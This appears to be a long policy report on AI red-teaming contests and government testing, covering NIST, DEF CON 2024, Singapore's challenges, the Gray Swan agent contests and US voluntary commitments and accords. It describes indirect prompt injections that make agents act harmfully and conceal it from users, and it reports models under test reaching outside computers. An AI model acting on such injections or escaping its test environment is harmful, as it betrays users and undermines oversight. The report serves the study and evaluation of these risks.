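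Later events make the fear of a clash look reasonable. In July 2025, the new administration used the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its Risk Management Framework. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reproduces the instruction in *Noteworthy* (2025), its annotated copy of the plan. The CAMLIS testers had been looking for disinformation, among other things. Still, the later instruction does not prove what officials had in mind the previous winter.

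Company representatives and NIST staff attended the exercise, so some people could use the results even though the report was not published. Testers elsewhere who relied on AI 600-1 lost out because they did not hear which parts had failed. There is no sign that the exercise replaced other testing, and it is unlikely to have made anyone complacent, since so few people knew what it had found.

Humane Intelligence also ran Singapore's bias challenge in late 2024 with the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the challenge provided data for building new benchmarks and identified areas for further work, which Singapore's government is pursuing. Their account is not neutral, since one of them works for the Singaporean authority. Still, Humane Intelligence produced a usable result with Singapore's government in the same season as its shelved report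 with the US government, which suggests that the quality of the testing was not the problem.

Close ties to the agency did not get the report published either. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) lists Chowdhury as a co-author and NIST associate. An organiser whose results depend on a government partner would do better to agree beforehand that it may publish them itself by a fixed date. The DEF CON organisers published late and without company names, but they did not need an agency's permission. NIST could publish this kind of work when it chose to. Its testing centre, CAISI, later published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, on another public contest.

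### The pilot results that NIST did publish

In November 2025 NIST released a report on the ARIA pilot, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations had submitted seven applications for the television, meal and travel scenarios. The evaluators combined annotators' judgements with testers' answers to questionnaires and produced scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The report includes these examples:

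| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (travel) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B (television) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C (meals) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each overall score equals the worst of the three results beside it, and a different kind of test produced the worst result for each application. Red-teaming alone would have made applications B and C look safer than their overall scores suggest. This supports ARIA's design over relying on a contest alone, though three examples are weak evidence. The model tests used very few prompts (eight for meals, all about hamburgers and hot dogs), and the three kinds of test used different questions. NIST also warns against comparing one application with another.

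The pilot report is also evidence against the broader theories about why the CAMLIS report was held up. NIST published the pilot report under the Trump administration, and its red-teaming instructions still describe the meal task as a stand-in for risks such as "harmful bias". The delay to the CAMLIS report was therefore not due to a ban on everything from ARIA. The pilot report may have been easier to release because it dealt with spoilers and recipes, and because its example scores identify the applications only by letter.

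Work on the method continued. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on a draft of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and in September NIST issued a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Both may help people design better tests, but neither is a test of a particular model.

### A hackathon and a new evaluation platform

In its July 2025 plan, the White House called on federal agencies to coordinate an AI hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for security weaknesses and other problems. The Decoder thought this ironic because NIST had just withheld the results of such testing.

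There is no public sign that the hackathon took place. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) tracked the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and found no public evidence either way on the other 33. Its summary covers several model evaluations by the US centre but no hackathon. In June 2026 the CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, backed an AI hackathon in San Diego, but its purpose was to build military software, not to find flaws in AI systems. Agencies may have held an unannounced closed event, but that would have added little to the public discussion of testing.

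In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is closer to sustained testing. Outside researchers contribute datasets that nobody else can see, developers volunteer their models, and NIST itself runs the models on the data. Secrecy matters because a model may have been trained on published test questions, and a high score could then reflect memory more than ability. NIST uses the same data and scoring for every model, so it can compare new models with old ones, which the CAMLIS exercise was not designed to do.

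AITE does not continue the work done at CAMLIS, however. Its first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and they measure how well a model performs, not whether someone can prompt it to help a terrorist. According to NIST's road map (2026), AITE launched with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST eventually aims to include hundreds of tasks.

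NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and to update it periodically. A leaderboard is harder to abandon unnoticed than a single report, because outsiders can see when the updates stop. But developers decide whether to submit their models, and under the road map the scope and timing of every phase depend on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part.

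## Later public competitions whose data went to government testers

The 2023 contest produced a dataset without company names, and outsiders could not trace any repairs to it. Organisers of later competitions tried to produce results that developers and government testers could use. At DEF CON in August 2024, participants wrote documented reports on one openly published model. Singapore's challenge that winter collected prompts in Asian languages for use in new tests. In 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran contests in which people attacked AI agents, and it gave the full data from one contest to the UK institute and the US centre.

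### Flaw reports at DEF CON 2024

The target in 2024 was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes unusually full details of its work. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. OLMo was far less capable than the leading models, so the contest gave outsiders no new access to the most capable systems. But the developer could be named, and its safety staff were in the room, judging reports as they came in. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) count 495 participants and 200 reports, for which the panel paid out $7,400. The paper is an insiders' account, co-written by the contest's organisers and the developer's staff.

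Participants were trying to disprove claims in the model card, the document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately filled it with claims too ambitious to be true. One, according to a CSET researcher who took part, was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. Each report had to show that the problem mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card.

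A single offensive answer does not contradict the card's claim, because a 95% refusal rate means an average of one failure in 20. A model with exactly that rate will answer at least one of 20 such questions about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), but four or more only about 1.6% of the time. Four answers out of 20 are therefore evidence against the claim, provided that the participant has not discarded any refusals. The contest's software logged every prompt and reply, so the judges could check this.

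A flaw report is more useful to a developer than one bad output. Given one bad output, the developer can block that wording, but the next tester will find another. A report on a whole class of requests, with a failure rate, helps the developer decide whether to retrain the model, add a filter or warn users. The developer can also rerun the same prompts to see whether the change worked.

The CSET researcher won the prize for the best single report by asking OLMo for legal advice, including summaries of nonexistent laws. Eight prompts worked reliably, but the judges wanted 20, so the researcher wrote 12 more. The developer then added a warning about professional advice to the model card. Outsiders could trace this change to a particular finding, unlike anything from 2023.

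It was also a modest change, because OLMo could still invent laws and the warning protected only people who read model cards. The Allen Institute's other documentation already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not seen it, so part of the flaw came from the contest's own paperwork. The judges made a more substantial discovery while working through the reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse instead of blocking the answer outright, which made the safeguards easier to get round. Participants also found attacks that the developer had not accounted for. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of both models to benefit.

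Good reports took a lot of judging because each one amounted to a small scientific paper. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known weakness. To keep people interested, the judges introduced a $50 prize for a striking single prompt alongside $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants then mass-produced single prompts that got past the safeguards, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for them. The change frustrated one security engineer who had relied on such prompts, but after several talks with the judges he produced more systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in all.

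The UK institute contributed Inspect, a software framework it had already published for writing tests of language models. Inspect has a standard format for recording the prompts, results and details of each test, and the judges used this format for the data behind every report. Participants could also use Inspect to run prompts automatically, which the CSET researcher considered a huge advantage for anyone prepared to learn it, but most people preferred a simpler web page built by the security company Dreadnode. McGregor and colleagues credit the institute with the framework and some example code, but mention no data going back to it.

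### Singapore's multilingual challenge

On the second day at DEF CON, the organisers limited reports to English because the judges struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. Three months later, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together people who could read those languages and several others. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) records 54 participants from nine countries at the November event, many of them experts in linguistics, sociology or cultural studies. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. They tested Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION under code names.

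The participants were looking for social bias, and they had to write as ordinary users would. The rules barred them from requesting a story about a woman failing at work because women are less capable, but let them ask whether to keep a new colleague who might soon be pregnant. Before the event, the national teams discussed which biases mattered in their own countries, and raised two that a list written for American English would have missed. The Indian team added caste, and the Vietnamese team pointed out that prejudice in their country tends to favour the old over the young.

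Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 conversations submitted in November and 1,887 of the 3,104 submitted in December, or about 60% each time. As in 2023, these are shares of submissions, not failure rates. IMDA also reported that 86% of the successes in November took a single prompt. The scoring must explain some of that, because a success with one prompt earned three points and a success with three prompts earned one. The organisers scored it this way because they wanted short questions for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions.

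In IMDA's figures, regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes and English for 31%. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it acknowledged that the participants' own language skills played a part. But the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), written by two members of the Japanese team, records that the teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India found it easier to get harmful answers in English, while the other teams found it easier in their own languages.

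Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators had to label each answer either harmful or not harmful. One had to judge an answer that suggested cities in Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner. A participant had flagged it as regional bias, but IMDA thought it might simply be sensible advice. Some prompts made the model choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have just picked the group named first, and swapping the order would have shown whether it did.

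IMDA said it would use the data to build benchmarks, and Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presented such initiatives as support for joint testing by the international network of government institutes. The network's later multilingual test, however, did not use the challenge's prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada in testing two models in ten languages. All 699 prompts came from three existing datasets, and the five kinds of harm covered did not include social bias.

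The challenge was connected to the joint test through at least nine people who worked on both, seven for IMDA and two in the Japanese team. Most already did this kind of work, so the challenge did not recruit them to it, but it gave them practice in judging model answers in several languages before they had to do so with other governments.

Unlike the challenge, the joint test put the same questions to the models in every language, so it could also measure the gap between languages. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within roughly 10–15% of the English ones. The harms and the models were different, so this does not refute the challenge's finding, but it suggests that the 69-to-31 split does not show the size of the gap. The institutes later used the joint test's method to test agents, as *Improving Methodologies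 for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains, and Singapore again ran the tests on its own Moonshot software.

IMDA repeated the challenge in January 2026 on a new subject. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes more than 80 participants from 14 countries trying to extract hidden information from simulated apps. Japan's AI safety institute was a partner, and the French and Korean institutes sent observers. A participant either obtains the hidden text or does not, so annotators no longer had to argue about what counted as a success. Officials told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), that they had moved from models to apps because citizens mostly encounter AI through apps. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the second challenge cannot show whether models have become less biased since the first.

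### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan's contests dealt with agents, models that can act through software, for example by reading email, editing code or clicking through a website. An agent that reads other people's documents is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of urgent messages, and hidden text in one of them might lead the agent to leave out a contract deadline.

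The first of these contests ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and covered both direct and hidden requests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people, against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. The UK institute sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the models were not yet on the market, so members of the public were doing a form of pre-deployment testing. Software judged the entries first, and government experts were available to rule on appeals. The US centre's part was brief, since Gray Swan (2025) announced it as a co-judge only four days before the end. Gray Swan's published rules offered the ten most successful participants possible fast-tracked job interviews at the UK institute, which would have been an unusually direct route from a contest to a permanent testing body.

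The UK institute, also known as UK AISI, later listed the contest among its own results and credited it with identifying 62,000 vulnerabilities. The 62,000 were successful attempts, an average of about 64 for each pairing of a model with a scenario, and many must have been repeats of the same trick.

A second contest, in late 2025, covered only hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model.

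This time the published results named the models. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were independent, chance would shift these rates by only about 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. They were not independent, because people reuse attacks that work, but the 17-fold difference would still be clear if those margins were several times larger. The 2023 contest, with about 38 submissions for each model and topic, could not have supported such a comparison.

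A low rate did not mean that a model was safe. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Unlike most real attackers, they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single attack of this kind, not as a forecast of how often such attacks will succeed.

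### Why attacks carried over in one direction

After the contest, the researchers ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, although they worked 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

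Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that many models share this weakness. Selection may explain much of the pattern more simply, since an attack that beats the hardest target is probably strong enough to beat easier ones. But if target difficulty were the only factor, those 44 attacks should have worked almost every time on weaker models. Luck accounts for part of the shortfall, because even an attack repeated on the same model often failed the second time. The rest probably reflects weaknesses specific to each model.

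Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same tendency among the models in the earlier contest, so it is unlikely to be specific to one event.

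This pattern makes attacks on the strongest models especially valuable to government testers, because those attacks are also a demanding test of other models. A test built from attacks on weak models, however, will make a strong model look more robust than it is. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, but most of the collection came from attacks on less robust models.

### Who received the data

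Dziemian and colleagues set out who was to get what:

| Recipient | Material from the second contest |
|---|---|
| UK institute and US centre | The full competition data |
| Companies that took part | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| The public | The test environment without the attack texts, and 95 attacks on a Qwen model |

The 95 public attacks had all failed against every closed model. Releasing only those was prudent, but it leaves independent researchers with the attacks that are least useful for testing frontier models. These researchers can ask Gray Swan to run a model against the larger collection.

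Under this arrangement a company could not study the attacks that had worked on a rival's closed model, while the two government bodies could compare all 13 models. Both bodies also commented on the scoring and the scenarios, and CAISI, the US centre, contributed to the methods of analysis. CAISI planned to use the data to advise on future contests and to improve its own security measurements, but it did not name a test that it had already changed. It also thought that comparing models in this way could help people choose between them.

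The companies decided how to respond to the contest's findings. Neither the paper nor CAISI's account identifies a repair resulting from the contest, and the data-sharing terms mention no duty to report one. Developers also seldom show outsiders a model's raw reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, which might reveal whether it had detected an attack and complied anyway. The government testers knew a good deal about how the models failed but had to rely on the companies to learn what had been done about it.

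### Prizes, sponsors and ageing data

In all these contests, the rewards shaped what participants submitted. Small bounties at DEF CON brought in single prompts, and Singapore's points system favoured short conversations. Gray Swan's first contest rewarded the total number of successes, which encourages people to repeat a working attack, though it also set aside $5,000 for beginners and $10,000 for finding cases where a model refused too much. Such incentives make the number of successes an even poorer guide to how models behave in ordinary use.

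The participants had also chosen to take part. Some serious attackers will have stayed away, since anyone with a method worth more than a share of the second contest's $40,000 prize fund has a reason to keep it private. Such a group is also likely to include few experts in medicine or law. McGregor and colleagues suspected they had coped with the judging at DEF CON partly because hackers have similar backgrounds and submit similar reports.

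Anthropic, one of the sponsors, proposed the second Gray Swan contest and advised on its design, and its models then did best. The paper has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but none from Google, whose model did worst. There is no sign of favouritism. Participants saw only random code names for the models, and in most scenarios software checked whether the harmful action had taken place. Bias in the choice of scenarios is harder to prevent. Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on coding agents may have succeeded less often because those scenarios resembled material from the models' safety training. A company that helps to write the scenarios could unintentionally give its own models the same advantage.

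The results also go out of date quickly. The researchers ran their collection of attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer who relied on the published ranking would already have misjudged Google's models.

Gray Swan responded by continuing to hold the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with both government bodies as partners. It also describes a new three-week competition against agents in the form customers use, which should show more about companies' complete products than a test with the filters off. By this point the contests had become a regular testing programme, although a private company runs it and AI developers help pay for it.

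Gray Swan intended to write new scenarios for each round, which keeps the test hard but makes it difficult to measure progress from one round to the next. Running a fixed sample of old attacks in every round would help, but companies that had received those attacks could have trained their models to resist them. The fairest sample would therefore be one that only the government testers had seen.

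## The White House voluntary commitments of 2023

In July 2023, a few weeks before the DEF CON contest, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The first commitment was to have both staff and outsiders red-team new models, which could have led to regular testing without a law. Researchers who checked the companies' public statements through the end of 2024 found evidence for only a little over half of what they had promised. An executive order made part of the testing commitment a legal duty in October 2023, but a new president revoked it less than fifteen months later. In September 2026, six companies signed a narrower pledge.

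### Eight promises

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2023, according to a copy of the White House announcement on Longterm Wiki, the administration added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

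| Subject | Promise | What the wording left open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models internally and externally for misuse, societal risks and national security risks | How much testing, and by which outsiders |
| Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | What to share, and when |
| Model weights | Invest in cybersecurity and in protection against dishonest insiders | How much protection is enough |
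| Outside reporting | Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example with bounties | Which flaws qualify |
| Provenance | Develop ways for users to recognise AI-made sound and images | How reliable they must be |
| Public reporting | Report what models can and cannot do, their proper uses, and safety tests | How much detail to give |
| Societal risks | Prioritise research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy | What counts as progress |
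| Society's challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education | What counts as support |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, which is why a separate commitment covers them.

Most of the promises describe an effort, so a company could keep them without achieving any particular result. For example, a company could keep the promise to invest in cybersecurity by spending slightly more on it. The provenance promise is easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a picture carries a watermark. Jennifer Wang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the three-page document never defined what would count as keeping a promise. They single out the pledge to protect children, which could mean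 stopping a model from producing abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots.

The White House also changed which models the promises covered. In July 2023 they applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this meant that companies had promised nothing about a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model, which made more sense for signatories that were behind the leaders. Neither version covered a new model that was weaker overall but unusually good at something dangerous.

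### The red-teaming promise

The red-teaming commitment was the most relevant to sustained testing. It listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, a model's control of other systems, and societal risks, as well as tests of whether a model could copy itself.

The company's own staff would do some of the testing and outsiders would do the rest. The company could choose the outsiders and decide what access they got. An expert with a week of chat access, a team with months of access to a version without safeguards, and the participants in the August contest at DEF CON would all count as external red-teamers.

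Companies were supposed to run the tests before release, because the promise was part of a general duty to ensure products were safe before the public got them. But the document set no minimum time for testing and no result that would stop a launch. It also required little retesting. If a company updated a model without making it more powerful overall, the update fell outside the promise, even if it weakened the safeguards.

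Under the commitment on public reporting, companies promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations and the adversarial testing they had used to decide whether a model was fit for release. A company could satisfy this with a summary. It did not have to name the testers, publish the attacks that worked or say what it had fixed. Outsiders need that information to repeat a test on the next model.

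### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers collected documents up to 31 December 2024, supplementing their own searches with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

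Two of the four researchers scored each of the 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Two people awarding points at random at the study's average rate would agree about half the time, so this is less impressive than it sounds, though the researchers call it substantial agreement. All four then discussed the other 117 cases. They published a reason and a source for every score, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the results.

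OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, five companies each scored 36.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average score is 54% in the abstract of the final conference version of the paper, 53.3% in its results, and 52.3% in an earlier preprint.

Scores on testing were uneven. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every risk on the list. Between four and 13 companies got the point for external red-teaming, since it was not among the indicators satisfied by at least 14 companies or those satisfied by at most three. The average for outside reporting was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero, although a company that offers a bounty normally wants people to know about it. Wang and colleagues connect this with earlier research, which found that unclear company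 policies discourage testing by outsiders who fear legal action.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. The paper's abstract gives it as 17% and the results section as 22.9%, but only the first figure can be right. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the other five earned at most two of the three points each, or ten of a possible 48 (21%). If OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, as the paper states, and Amazon and Google got one each, the average is 16.7%. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme against insider threats.

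Some points required almost no effort. All 16 companies got one for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US centre. The average for provenance was 92.2%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. If those eight companies received all four provenance points automatically, leaving those points out would lower the overall average from 53.3% to 50%.

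The indicators also carry equal weight, which favours companies that publish a lot. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and red-teaming for three, so a company that did no red-teaming could still score 90%. The individual indicators are therefore much more informative about testing than the ranking is.

### What the scores can show

A score of zero may mean that the company did nothing, or that it did something but didn't disclose it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence. Withholding information is easiest to justify for model weights, because detailed descriptions of security measures help attackers. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

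A company could, however, earn a point just by making a statement. Microsoft and OpenAI earned points for weight security by stating that they had secure research environments, which nobody outside could inspect. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues deliberately credited useful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them. They did not accept every claim, and refused Salesforce credit for its bug bounty because the company had not said whether the bounty covered its AI systems.

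Companies that signed later had less time to publish anything. Apple had only about five months, so its score of 13.3% is not comparable with the rest. But the difference in time explains little of the gap between the July signatories, which averaged 69.0%, and the September signatories, which averaged 44.6%. The September group had 15 months, only two fewer than the July group. Inflection signed in July and scored 36.7%, below the September average.

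The other six July signatories took the top six places, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 explains little of the gap of about 34 percentage points between members and non-members. More likely, members scored higher because they built the most powerful models and already employed people to test them. Several of the September signatories mostly did not develop models, so promises about protecting weights made little sense for them.

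The study has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that did not sign, so it can show which promises a company had publicly documented, but not whether signing had changed its behaviour. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to answer that question themselves, in reports published six months after making a commitment. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments with the steps it had taken.

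### The first anniversary and the companies' replies

Two publications had already reviewed the commitments in July 2024. *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the seven original signatories, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting. The later scores are largely consistent with these findings.

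The other review was Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that most companies were technically keeping most of the promises, but often weakly. The bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for some flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. He thought the wording was so loose that even this programme arguably complied.

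Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it did not test for this specifically, but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a precursor. That assessment is relevant but not equivalent, because a model that is poor at breaking into computers might still be able to copy itself if someone had given it the passwords.

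Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, so this could not lower OpenAI's score, which was the highest. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can test for every risk on the list and publish a good description while still giving its testers too little time. The commitments required testing and publication but did not address how much time testers should have.

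Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, complained that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were still a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

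Company replies from six months later show how hard it was to judge progress. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what specific actions they had taken on each promise. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company had tested its Nova models extensively in-house and had worked with other companies on ways to red-team for weapons risks and deception. She did not name those companies or give any results.

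Google's reply, in the same collection, was more detailed and went through the promises one by one. Under red-teaming, it listed continuing tests of its frontier models, a new team for harmful content, and its part in a $10 million fund for outside research on AI safety. These are useful, but Google did not name any outsider there who had tested one of its models. Outside tests may well have taken place, since the reply was a list of highlights following a fuller update in 2023. Under information sharing, Google listed its signing of another set of voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024, which is weak evidence that it kept the first set.

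### From a promise to a reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave part of the red-teaming promise legal force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing the most powerful new models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and their red-team test results. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

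The order required companies to report to the government. It did not send government testers into the companies or require companies to tell the public anything. But officials would get results, rather than the summaries offered under the voluntary commitments, whether or not the company wanted to share them. They would also learn how companies protected model weights, the subject on which the public record had the least information. A company that preferred not to publish its arrangements for protecting weights, and so received a zero from Wang and colleagues, would have had to describe them to the government if its model was above the threshold.

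The order came about three months after the first companies signed the commitments. It did not legally depend on them, but they did not prevent it either. When the White House announced the commitments, it said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and would take "decisive action". In this case, a stronger duty soon followed the voluntary pledge and covered some of the same ground, as people who see the two as complements would expect.

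President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, keeps the full text under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* and marks it as defunct. The revocation ended the reporting duty but not the voluntary commitments, which the companies had made separately. Officials could still receive test results from companies that agreed to provide them, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the US centre. But the government lost its means of getting results from companies that did not agree.

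In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release. Developers could decline this review, whereas the 2023 order had required them to report. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore overstates the similarity when it describes the new order as a full circle.

### The accord of September 2026

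On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The signing followed a series of incidents in which models under test had reached computers outside their test environments. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such cases.

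*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the chief executive of Meta, one of the companies the accord covers, had the idea for it after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and then circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials helped to shape it. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had been among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments. Only five of the 16 companies that made those commitments signed the accord. The sixth signatory, xAI, was not among the 16 and is now part of SpaceX.

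*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company deals with the problems.

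| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Outside check | External red-teaming of models | External audit of the company's controls |
| Who receives findings | The public, in summary | A committee of the company's board |
| Deadlines | None | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
| Penalties | None | None |

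A red-teamer looks for ways to make a model misbehave, while an auditor of controls checks whether the company's own monitoring works as intended. If a company monitors its models for attempts to reach the internet but not for attempts to mislead users, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works even though nobody had looked for deception. However, the accord allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, so a company could hire someone to test its models directly.

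The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in requiring companies to follow up on known problems. Someone inside the company must check that it has dealt with them, an outsider must check the controls, and both must report to directors with the power to act. Without such follow-up, red-teamers may find a fault and hear nothing more about it, as happened after DEF CON.

The accord originally had no timetable, but the White House announced one on 3 December 2026 after officials met the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By that date, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet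 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. The order of the steps is awkward, though, because the auditors must be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a board committee could hold its first review on the day the standards take effect, before an auditor has examined anything. Each company sets its own standards, so it can pass by choosing easy ones.

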